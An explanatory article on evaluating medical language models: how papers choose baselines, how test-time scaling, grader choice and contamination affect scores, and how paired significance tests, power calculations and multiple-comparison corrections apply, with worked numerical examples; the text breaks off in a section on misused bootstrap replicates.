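# How papers on medical language models choose baselines, test significance and report superiority

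## What a claim of superiority for a medical language model consists of

A medical language model is a large language model adapted for medical uses, such as helping with diagnosis, drafting medical records and explaining things to patients. A paper introducing a new one usually reports that the model beats general-purpose models, earlier medical models or both, and supports the claim with a table of test scores. The results depend on what the paper compares, how it asks the questions and how it marks the answers, and different choices can change the ranking of the models.

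### How developers make a medical model

Most teams build a medical language model by taking an existing general model, called the base model, and training it further on medical text or medical questions. This step is called medical adaptation. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve pairs of base and adapted models. Meditron-70B is Meta's Llama 2 70B trained further on clinical guidelines and research articles. BioMistral-7B is a small model from the company Mistral trained further on open-access medical papers. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed their training texts.

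Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a training recipe in more detail. To make the text-only version of MedGemma 27B, Google started from its general model, Gemma 3 27B. A larger "teacher" model answered questions from several public medical collections, plus about 200,000 similar questions it had generated, and Gemma 3 was trained to imitate its answers. Google then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The public collections included 9,275 practice questions from the MedQA exam, and Google later tested the model on a separate set of MedQA questions.

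In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to the question in a library of medical sources and gives them to the model along with the question. The model itself is unchanged. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built an early system of this kind, with 18 medical textbooks as the library. Two doctors judged that the books held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled US exam questions. A retrieval system's score measures the combined performance of the model, the library and the search program.

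### What the tests consist of

Jin and colleagues built their system to try out MedQA, a now widely used exam collection that they introduced in the same paper. Its English part holds 12,723 multiple-choice questions from US medical board exams and mock exams, all freely available online, with 1,273 set aside for testing. One question describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, a recent holiday with unprotected sex, white cells in the urine and a negative culture, and asks for the most likely cause, which is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Jin and colleagues removed one wrong option from each question at random, leaving four, so guessing yields about 25%. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7%. In *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 95.1%.

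An exam leaves out most of what a conversation with a patient involves. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to try to cover that part. It contains 5,000 health conversations, mostly written by language models, and the model under test has to write the next reply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for the conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion names one thing that a good or bad reply would do; *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives factual accuracy and appropriate escalation as examples. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conversations are mostly with patients, so the score covers little of the work that doctors do among themselves.

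Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. For example, a conversation might have three criteria: +10 for telling the patient to call an ambulance, +6 for asking about other medicines and −8 for naming a wrong dose. A reply that does all three earns 8 of a possible 16 points, or 50%. A reply that only names the wrong dose gets −50%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the final score as the average over all conversations, with each counted equally however many criteria it has.

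The choice of grader can change a model's score by more than most papers' winning margins. OpenAI reported 53.0% for its open model gpt-oss-120b at the low reasoning setting, with GPT-4.1 as grader. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Swiss university EPFL that retrains six general models on one public medical corpus, ran the same model at the same setting. One grader gave the replies 59.9%, and another gave the same replies 69.3%. The paper therefore compares models only on scores from the same grader and does not compare its scores with published ones.

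Ratings by clinicians are the oldest and most expensive method. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023 and found that 80 relied on ratings by medical professionals alone and 53 relied on exam questions. Nearly two-thirds of the studies with ratings used 50 queries or fewer, and the most common number of raters was two. Raters can notice unsafe or muddled answers that an exam would never reveal, but they often disagree. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured how often clinicians on EPFL's rating platform agreed about which of two answers was safer, and found agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

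### One results table, taken apart

The main table of exam scores in Google's 2025 report is a representative example. It has fourteen rows of models and eleven columns of tests. The extract here keeps seven rows and two columns, and adds each model's type and the source of its score.

| Model | Kind | MedQA, % right (1,273 questions) | AfriMed-QA, % right (25 questions) | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
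| MedGemma 27B, with test-time scaling | medical | 87.7 | 84.0 | Google's own run |
| Gemma 3 27B | base model of MedGemma | 74.9 | 72.0 | Google's own run |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | medical | 78.2 | none | copied |
| JSL-MedLlama 3 8B | medical | 61.4* | none | copied |
| GPT-4o | general | 86.5 | 80.0 | Google's own run |
| DeepSeek R1 | general | 90.1 | 92.0 | Google's own run |
| o3 | general | 93.3 | 84.0 | Google's own run |

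A baseline is any model, system or group of people that authors compare a new model against. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B scores 12.8 points (about 163 questions) higher than its base model and 1.2 points (about 15 questions) higher than GPT-4o, but 5.6 points lower than o3. MedGemma would have ranked first if Google had shown only Gemma 3 and the other medical models. Google included the stronger general models, and claims superiority over Gemma 3 of the same size but only "competitive performance" with much larger models. Baselines also go out of date. In the 2026 report, the new MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 69.1% on MedQA, while Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of similar size, scored 76.8%. Qwen3 VL 4B came out about half a year after Gemma 3, which MedGemma 1.5 is built on.

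The first row is labelled as using test-time scaling, which means extra computation while the model works out its answer, for instance through longer reasoning. The Gemma 3 row has no such label, so some of the 12.8 points may come from the extra computation rather than from medical training. A model's name can also be ambiguous. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives 85.3% on MedQA for "MedGemma 1 27B", against 87.7% a year earlier, but the same column includes scores on X-ray images, which the text-only model cannot process, so the figure must belong to a version that accepts images. Google had also revised its prompts in the meantime, and its researchers note that changing a prompt sometimes had a significant effect on the scores.

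A model can also lose marks because of how its answers are read. A marking program typically looks for a letter in a fixed place and counts anything else as wrong. Warner and colleagues found that smaller models and medical models were more likely to give the right answer in the wrong form. In the EPFL project, a base model, OLMo-2-32B, had the formatting problem. A strict marking program could not parse 6.4% of its exam answers, and medical training appeared to raise its average by 4.9 points. With a more forgiving program, the gain was 1.7 points.

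MedGemma's 87.7 is a self-reported result, a score that a model's own developers measured and published. The figures for OpenBioLLM and JSL-MedLlama are copied scores, which Google took from earlier reports without retesting the models under its own conditions. The asterisk on JSL-MedLlama's 61.4 does not mark statistical significance, as it does in many papers, but indicates that the score comes from the version of MedQA with all the original options, which is harder than the four-option version used in the rest of the column. A self-reported score can still be accurate. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran both Google models themselves and got 87.4% for MedGemma, almost exactly Google's number. They got 76.9% for Gemma 3, two points above Google's figure, which reduced MedGemma's lead over Gemma 3 from 12.8 points to 10.5.

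The AfriMed-QA scores in the extract are much weaker evidence than the MedQA scores. Each question in AfriMed-QA, a collection of African exam questions, is worth four points, so MedGemma's 12-point lead over its base model comes from three questions. Google put each question to each model once. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated so that if one drew many fresh sets of questions of the same kind, 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the model's true rate of right answers. Google's table has no such intervals, but MedGemma's runs from roughly 86 to 89% on MedQA and from roughly 65 to 94% on AfriMed-QA.

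It has no significance test either. Such a test produces a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Researchers commonly call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the chance that the claim is false. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) caution in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that with enough data any trivial difference becomes significant, and that the lack of a significant result does not show that two methods are equal.

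Bold type is the least informative way to claim superiority. It marks the highest score in a group, and each paper chooses its own groups. Google's 2026 report bolds the best small model and the best large model separately, so 85.3 and 95.1 are both in bold for MedQA. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also bold the best results, but they print a 95% interval beside each gain. Their medical version of Gemma 3 27B averages 0.58 points more than the original on four exams, with an interval from −0.3 to +1.4. Because that interval includes zero, the original might well score higher on another set of questions.

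### Three claims in one sentence

"Our model outperforms existing models" may mean only that the model scored higher on this test. In this sense, MedGemma outperformed Gemma 3 on AfriMed-QA because it answered three more questions correctly, whatever a significance test would show.

Most readers will take the claim more broadly, to mean that the model is better on questions of this kind, including questions it hasn't been asked. The test needs enough questions to support that claim, and a small lead often fails to carry over to new questions. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging competitions that scored every entry on two separate test sets. In five of them, scores shifted between the two sets by more than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top tenth. Those entries were image programs, but the same arithmetic applies to small leads between language models.

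The test questions must also not have been in the model's training data. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in that data, lets a model answer from memory, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* raises this possibility for old public benchmarks. It is easy to introduce by accident. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked their 600,361 training items for overlap with their tests, they removed 4,197 (0.7%). Of those, 2,892 matched questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection whose test portion has only 4,183 questions.

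Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the kind of question. EPFL's medical version of Gemma 3 27B and Google's MedGemma 27B share a base model, and neither leads on every test. MedGemma leads by 6.7 points on the average of four exams. The EPFL model leads by 1.4 points on HealthBench, but it writes longer replies, and after a correction for length MedGemma leads by 2.2 points. When three language models voted on pairs of answers to doctors' trick cases, the EPFL model won 57.1% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

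A paper that presents a corpus or a training method usually makes the further claim that its way of training is better. Only a comparison with the base model can support this claim, and both models must have the same prompts, scoring and computation per question. Jeong and colleagues describe an unequal comparison in which Meditron-70B's developers trained their model on MedMCQA questions and then compared it with Clinical-Camel-70B, which received no such training for the comparison. Results from one base model are also weak evidence for a method. The EPFL recipe raised the exam average of Apertus-70B, a Swiss general model, by 5.3 points, but for three of the six base models the change was too small to distinguish from zero. In the same tests, MedGemma's recipe raised Gemma 3's exam average by 7.3 points but did not improve its HealthBench score, which was 54.8% for MedGemma and 55.4% for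 its base model.

A hospital that buys a product gets one version of one package, so it needs to know how well that package answers the questions its staff and patients will ask, compared with the alternatives, including a general model. It has little interest in whether the medical training is what helped. Buyers may find such comparisons disputed. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reported in 2026 that after a study in *Nature Medicine* tested two products for doctors against general models, both vendors attacked the study. A researcher who wants to reuse a training recipe does need to know whether the medical training produced the gain. If the published gain came from extra computation or a badly prompted baseline, repeating the recipe on a newer base model will take the same work and may bring no gain.

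## How to test whether one model beats another on the same questions

Suppose that two language models answer the same 500 multiple-choice questions. Model A gets 430 right (86%) and model B gets 415 right (83%), so A leads by 3 points. Sorting the questions by who got them right gives a two-by-two table:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 385 | 45 | 430 |
| A wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
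| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

Only the broader claim that A is also better on other questions of the same kind needs a significance test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test set as a random draw from a large, unseen pool. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same average score over the whole pool, and every p-value is calculated by assuming this is true.

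Most of the tests are much older than language models. Frank Wilcoxon published his in 1945, and Quinn McNemar published his in 1947. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) classifies these tests for researchers who build language software. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) drew the same field's attention to power, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

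### The same lead with and without pairing

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if each model had answered its own separate set of 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap, then combines the errors of the two scores:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{500}} = 2.29 \text{ points}$$

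The 3-point gap is 1.31 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.19. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.29, or −1.5 to +7.5 points.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly moves. A paired analysis therefore starts from the difference on each question: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if the models do equally well. Write *b* for the 45 questions that only A got right and *c* for the 30 that only B got right. The standard error of the average difference is

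$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.0009}{500}} = 1.73 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval shrinks to −0.4 to +6.4 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it takes no extra questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the larger the reduction.

McNemar's test applies the same idea to right-or-wrong answers. It leaves out the 425 questions on which the models did equally well and uses only the 75 discordant ones. If the models are equally good, each discordant question is like a coin toss between them. The test statistic is

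$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{75} = 3.0$$

and the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom turns it into a p-value of about 0.08.

The test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring. The exact version calculates the chance that 75 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 45 to 30. Both give a p-value just over 0.10 here. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, uses the exact version below 25 discordant questions and the corrected version above. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated the versions on sets of 500 questions and found that all had false-positive rates close to the intended 5%. In simulations meant to give 80% power, the plain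 version typically detected the difference 79% of the time, and the exact and corrected versions 76%.

The choice of version of McNemar's test rarely matters except near the significance threshold, but the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters more. Dror and colleagues use a one-sided null hypothesis, that the new model is no better than the old one. A one-sided test halves the p-value of the plain McNemar's test to 0.04, which makes A's lead "significant". Researchers who choose the one-sided test after seeing which model won are in effect running a two-sided test and reporting half its p-value.

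### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Many papers report an interval for each model and leave the reader to compare them. In the example, A's interval of 83.0 to 89.0% overlaps B's interval of 79.7 to 86.3%, which seems to suggest that the models are indistinguishable.

But the intervals depend only on the totals, which don't show how often the models disagreed. Suppose A alone had been right on 20 questions and B alone on 5. The totals would still be 430 and 415, and both intervals would be the same, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.003. With these totals, the p-value could be as low as about 0.0001, if A got everything right that B did plus 15 more, or as high as about 0.23, if the models never missed the same question.

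Even on separate sets of questions, two models' scores can differ significantly while their 95% confidence intervals overlap. When two equally wide intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, far below the usual threshold. If two such intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which compares models that write software tests, treats non-overlapping intervals as a significant difference and adds McNemar's test for pairs of models.

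*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, shows the problem in real data. Six models judged the same 30 cases, and their intervals overlapped substantially. The exact McNemar's test still gave p-values below 0.05 for some pairs, including the two comparisons the paper relies on most. Only one of those two remained significant after correction for the number of pairs tested.

A reader who has only the total scores can still calculate how much two models' results must overlap for a lead to be significant. In Google's 2025 table, MedGemma 27B leads GPT-4o by about 15 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. By the plain McNemar's test, that lead is significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on 57 questions or fewer, or 4.5% of the set. Each model missed more than 150 questions, so most of the questions they missed would have to be the same.

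### Tests for graded scores

McNemar's test applies only to answers marked right or wrong, so it does not work for a HealthBench conversation, where one reply may earn 50% and another 35%. The other paired tests use the difference in score on each item, *D*, which can be any size.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s_D* is the standard deviation of the differences. It suits average scores over many items. With few items it also requires that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Dror and colleagues count its use on right-or-wrong answers as a mistake, whereas Miller applies nearly the same formula to them. With 500 questions the dispute has no practical effect: the t-test gives 0.08, like McNemar's test.

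The paired bootstrap uses simulation instead of a formula. It draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps both models' results. The method then computes the gap between the models and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these gaps is the interval, which again runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 points. To get a p-value, one subtracts the observed average difference from every question's difference, so that the average becomes zero, and then resamples. The p-value is the share of resamples with a gap of 3 points or more in either direction, which here is about 0.09.

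Bootstrapping is most useful for scores that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages. More replicates make the ends of the interval steadier but add no information about the models. A t-test that counted the 10,000 replicates as observations would make almost any gap significant.

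A permutation test relies on the fact that, if the models are interchangeable, the labels "A" and "B" carry no information. For each question one tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' results. One then recomputes the gap and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

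When both models answer a question correctly, or both get it wrong, swapping their answers doesn't change the difference between their scores. For right-or-wrong answers, only the 75 discordant questions therefore affect the result, which matches that of the exact McNemar's test. The method also works for more complicated scores. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to compare classifiers on 900 Reddit comments, randomly swapping the two models' predictions and recalculating the difference between their scores each time.

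The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, instead of using their exact values. Suppose A's scores on five conversations differ from B's by +12, +5, −3, +8 and +1 points. From smallest to largest, the sizes are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The only negative difference has rank 2, so the positive ranks add up to 13 and the negative ranks to 2. If the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, and 6 of the 32 possible sign patterns are at least this uneven, which gives a p-value of 0.19. For larger samples of *m* non-zero differences without ties, the test compares the sum of positive ranks with its expected value, *m*(*m*+1)/4, using the variance *m*(*m*+1)(2*m*+1)/24.

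The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme scores have limited effect on it. This can be a drawback in medicine. Suppose model A scores 2 points higher than model B on nine conversations and 30 points lower on the tenth, where it recommends a dangerous dose. The rank sums favour A by 45 to 10, although A's average score is 1.2 points lower.

| Test | Outcome it suits | One observation | p in the example |
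|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test | scores on different questions, or totals only | one model's answer | 0.19 |
| McNemar's test, plain | right or wrong | a question both models answered | 0.08 |
| McNemar's test, exact | right or wrong, few discordant questions | a question both models answered | 0.11 |
| Paired t-test | average of graded scores | a question, conversation or patient | 0.08 |
| Paired bootstrap | almost any score, with hundreds of items | a question, conversation or patient | 0.09 |
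| Permutation test | almost any score | a question, conversation, patient or run | 0.11 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | graded scores with extreme values | a question, conversation, patient or run | 0.08 |

### What counts as one observation

All these tests assume the observations are independent. Dror and colleagues point out that language data rarely meet this condition, because many sentences come from the same article or author. Medical benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one patient. A model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong, so five questions about one patient provide less information than five questions about different patients.

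Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which first adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, *k*:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i \in k}(D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

If the errors within a cluster point the same way, they pile up before squaring and the standard error grows. Kotawala uses a quicker approximation, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

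$$DE = 1 + (m-1) \times ICC$$

Here *m* is the average number of questions per cluster and *ICC* is the correlation between differences in the same cluster. Suppose the 500 questions in the example concern 100 patients, with five questions each, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.4, the interval widens to between −1.0 and +7.0 points, and the p-value rises from 0.08 to 0.14.

Questions that come in related groups can make the standard error much larger. Miller measured Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general exam collection, into their 14 subjects. Detecting one model's 6.6-point lead over the next seemed to require only 432 questions, but required 13,621 after the correction for clustering, because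 the lead came mainly from particular subjects. The choice of clusters matters too. The full set was too small to separate four of nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard when the clusters were random, six when they were subjects and all nine when they were levels of difficulty. Authors should therefore base the grouping on how the questions were collected, and choose it before looking at the results. For HealthBench, the natural unit is the conversation, not the single marking criterion.

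Repeated answers raise a similar issue. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran three models 100 times on each of 518 MedQA questions and 90 rare-disease cases, with each of five prompts. How consistent the answers were did not correlate with how accurate they were. A single run therefore mixes two sources of chance, the choice of questions and the choice of words. If a model answers each question *K* times and one averages the marks for each question, the variance of its score is

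$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance between answers to the same question}}{K}\right]$$

Asking a model each question several times reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in its answers, not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 500 questions still count as 500 observations, and treating them as 5,000 would make the standard error much too small. Averaging the answers to each question gives fractional scores, so a paired t-test, a bootstrap or a permutation test replaces McNemar's test, which needs right-or-wrong scores. Miller advises against making the model less random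 just to reduce the variance, because that changes the model being tested.

Averaging several answers per question can make a paired test much more sensitive when the models are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, random variation in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with one answer per problem must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test, or by 8 points in a paired test. Averaging many answers per problem reduces the difference needed for a paired test to between 2 and 4 points.

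Training also introduces chance, because training the same model twice with different random starting values produces two slightly different models. In *Statistical significance testing*, a blog post on machine translation, a paired bootstrap favoured one of two systems with a p-value of 0.03, although they differed only in their random starting values. One system may really translate better than the other, but that difference can't be credited to a training method. To show that a training method is better, one must train several models with it and several without, and treat each training run as an observation.

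### How many questions a comparison needs

By convention, researchers aim for 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05. If *d* is the share of discordant questions and *δ* the true gap, both as fractions, the number of questions is

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

The two *z* values are 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The shorter form drops *δ*² from the numerator because it is much smaller than *d*. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

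| True gap | 10% discordant | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 19,600 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 780 |

If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions, as in the example, MedQA's 1,273 test questions are just about enough to detect a true gap of 3 points. A test with 500 questions has only about a 41% chance of detecting that gap. Detecting a true gap of 1.2 points, the size of MedGemma's lead over GPT-4o, would take about 8,200 questions.

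Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the true gap. With 500 questions and 75 of them discordant, a lead must be at least 17 questions, or 3.4 points, to be significant by the plain McNemar's test. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result in A's favour shows a lead more than three times the true gap. Card and colleagues simulated a 500-question test in which the models disagree on 10% of questions and the true gap is 2 points. Power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

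Researchers should calculate power before the experiment. Card and colleagues warn that computing it afterwards from the observed gap only restates the p-value. Researchers can estimate the share of discordant questions from a pilot or a separate set of practice questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, Card and colleagues found that agreement between models on the practice questions predicted agreement on the test questions almost perfectly.

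Miller's version of the formula treats noise from the questions separately from noise in the answers, so researchers can also use it to judge when repeated answers are worth collecting. With 198 questions and plausible values for the other inputs, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller derives the formula for paired differences, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

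Kotawala also describes a mistake people can make with common power calculators. Several of these calculators return the number of questions needed for an unpaired comparison, and a user may try to correct for pairing by multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models. The result is about half the number needed. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this method gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

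Human ratings need even more care, because scores vary between raters as well as between answers. Card and colleagues used several large rating datasets to simulate a study with three raters and 100 items, the most common design at a 2019 language conference. With the variation found in most of those datasets, this design had less than 80% power to detect a difference between systems smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Most of the medical rating studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed were even smaller.

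### Limits at small numbers

Some tests are too small to reach significance whatever the result. In the exact McNemar's test, the p-value is lowest when the same model answers all *k* discordant questions correctly, which gives 2 × (1/2)^*k*. This is 0.0625 for five questions and 0.031 for six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six discordant questions. MedGemma answered three more of the 25 AfriMed-QA questions correctly than its base model did. Even if the base model got none of the questions right that MedGemma missed, the p-value would be 0.25.

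If a new method wins all five paired training runs, the two-sided Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the wins. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* reports a Wilcoxon test on five scores, one for each fifth of the data, next to its permutation test on 900 comments. With only five scores, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can never give a p-value below 0.05, but the permutation test easily can.

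Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained small image and text models three times with and without various changes. On a news-sorting task, one change raised accuracy by about 1 point. An unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, and a permutation test on the three paired differences gave 0.24. With three runs, the permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, apart from simulation error, so it could not have found any improvement significant. Du nevertheless presents its result as healthy caution. The bootstrap interval in the same experiment is too lenient. Resampling three positive numbers can only produce positive averages, so the interval excludes zero whenever the new method scores higher in all three runs, which happens one time in eight even if the method has no effect. Both methods need more runs, and the permutation test needs at least six to reach significance at the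 0.05 level.

Intervals can also be unreliable with small samples. Most rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of test sets with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were intervals that used clustered standard errors for clustered questions. If a model answers all 25 questions in a test correctly, the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%.

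For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval for 25 right answers out of 25 runs from 87 to 100%. For the difference between two models on a small shared set, the paper recommends a Bayesian method that takes account of the pairing. It declines to say how many questions make the usual formula safe.

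### Several comparisons at once

If two models are equally good, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across five such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Across eleven tests, one for each test collection in Google's 2025 table, it is 43%. Comparisons that share questions or models are not independent, so these figures would change, but the problem would remain.

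Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.01, and only the first passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the first two pass. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but Holm's never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

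The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. In this example, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.01, the second smallest with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones, so four differences pass. This method may suit a first search for promising results, but the stricter protection is more appropriate for a headline claim that a model is superior.

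Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions needed. With five comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,950 questions instead of 1,300. Developers can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

A results table does not always show how many comparisons were made. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), a study of models for drones, notes that its statistical tests do not account for choosing among many candidate models. A team that tries ten versions of a medical model on the test questions and publishes the best has the same problem, even if the paper reports only one p-value. The team can avoid this problem by using separate practice questions to choose the version.

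### The case against significance tests

Some statisticians would give up significance tests altogether. Dror and colleagues cite several such proposals and link them to the difficulty of meeting the assumption that observations are independent. Another objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. Kotawala describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The plain McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level, although both tests use the same data.

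A p-value also does not show how large the lead is. With 100,000 questions and 15% of them discordant, a lead of a quarter of a percentage point is statistically significant, but few hospitals would change products for it. In the worked example, the lead is not significant, but the interval of −0.4 to +6.4 points includes leads large enough to matter. Miller recommends publishing the difference between the models with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between their scores.

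Card and colleagues defend significance tests because papers already claim that new models are better than old ones, and a test is a convenient summary of the evidence. Replacing tests with confidence intervals would leave the same technical problems. A 95% interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a p-value below 0.05 from the matching test, so both fail under the same conditions.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of how likely different gaps between the models were before the experiment. It combines the prior with the data to give the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not provide. If the prior treats every gap as equally likely, the worked example gives a 96% probability that A is better and an 88% probability that it is better by more than 1 point. The second figure is useful to a buyer, who may not care about smaller leads.

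But "96% likely to be better" sounds much stronger than "p = 0.08", even though both come from the same 75 discordant questions. The result also depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use priors that favour no particular level of accuracy, so that the data determine the result. Someone who has seen many small gains disappear might instead start by assuming that the gap is probably within 2 points of zero. With a bell-curve prior of that width, the best estimate of A's lead falls from 3 points to 1.7, and the probability that it exceeds 1 point falls from 88% to 71%.

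## Simulations of misused bootstraps and paired tests

In a simulation, the researcher decides beforehand whether one model is better than the other, so they can count a test's false positives and measure its power. Training the same model twice and comparing the two versions gives a similar check on real data.

### Counting bootstrap replicates as observations

In the worked example, model A got 15 more of the 500 questions right than model B, and a correct paired test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 bootstrap replicates, notes both models' scores on each and runs a paired t-test on the 30 pairs of scores. The gaps average about 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.73 points. That standard deviation is already the standard error of the gap, which is what a bootstrap estimates. The t-test treats it as the spread of 30 independent measurements and divides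 it by √30:

$$t = \frac{3}{1.73/\sqrt{30}} \approx 9.5$$

The p-value falls below one in a billion. With 1,000 replicates, *t* is about 55. The evaluator can make *t* as large as they like by adding replicates, even though the models have still answered only 500 questions.

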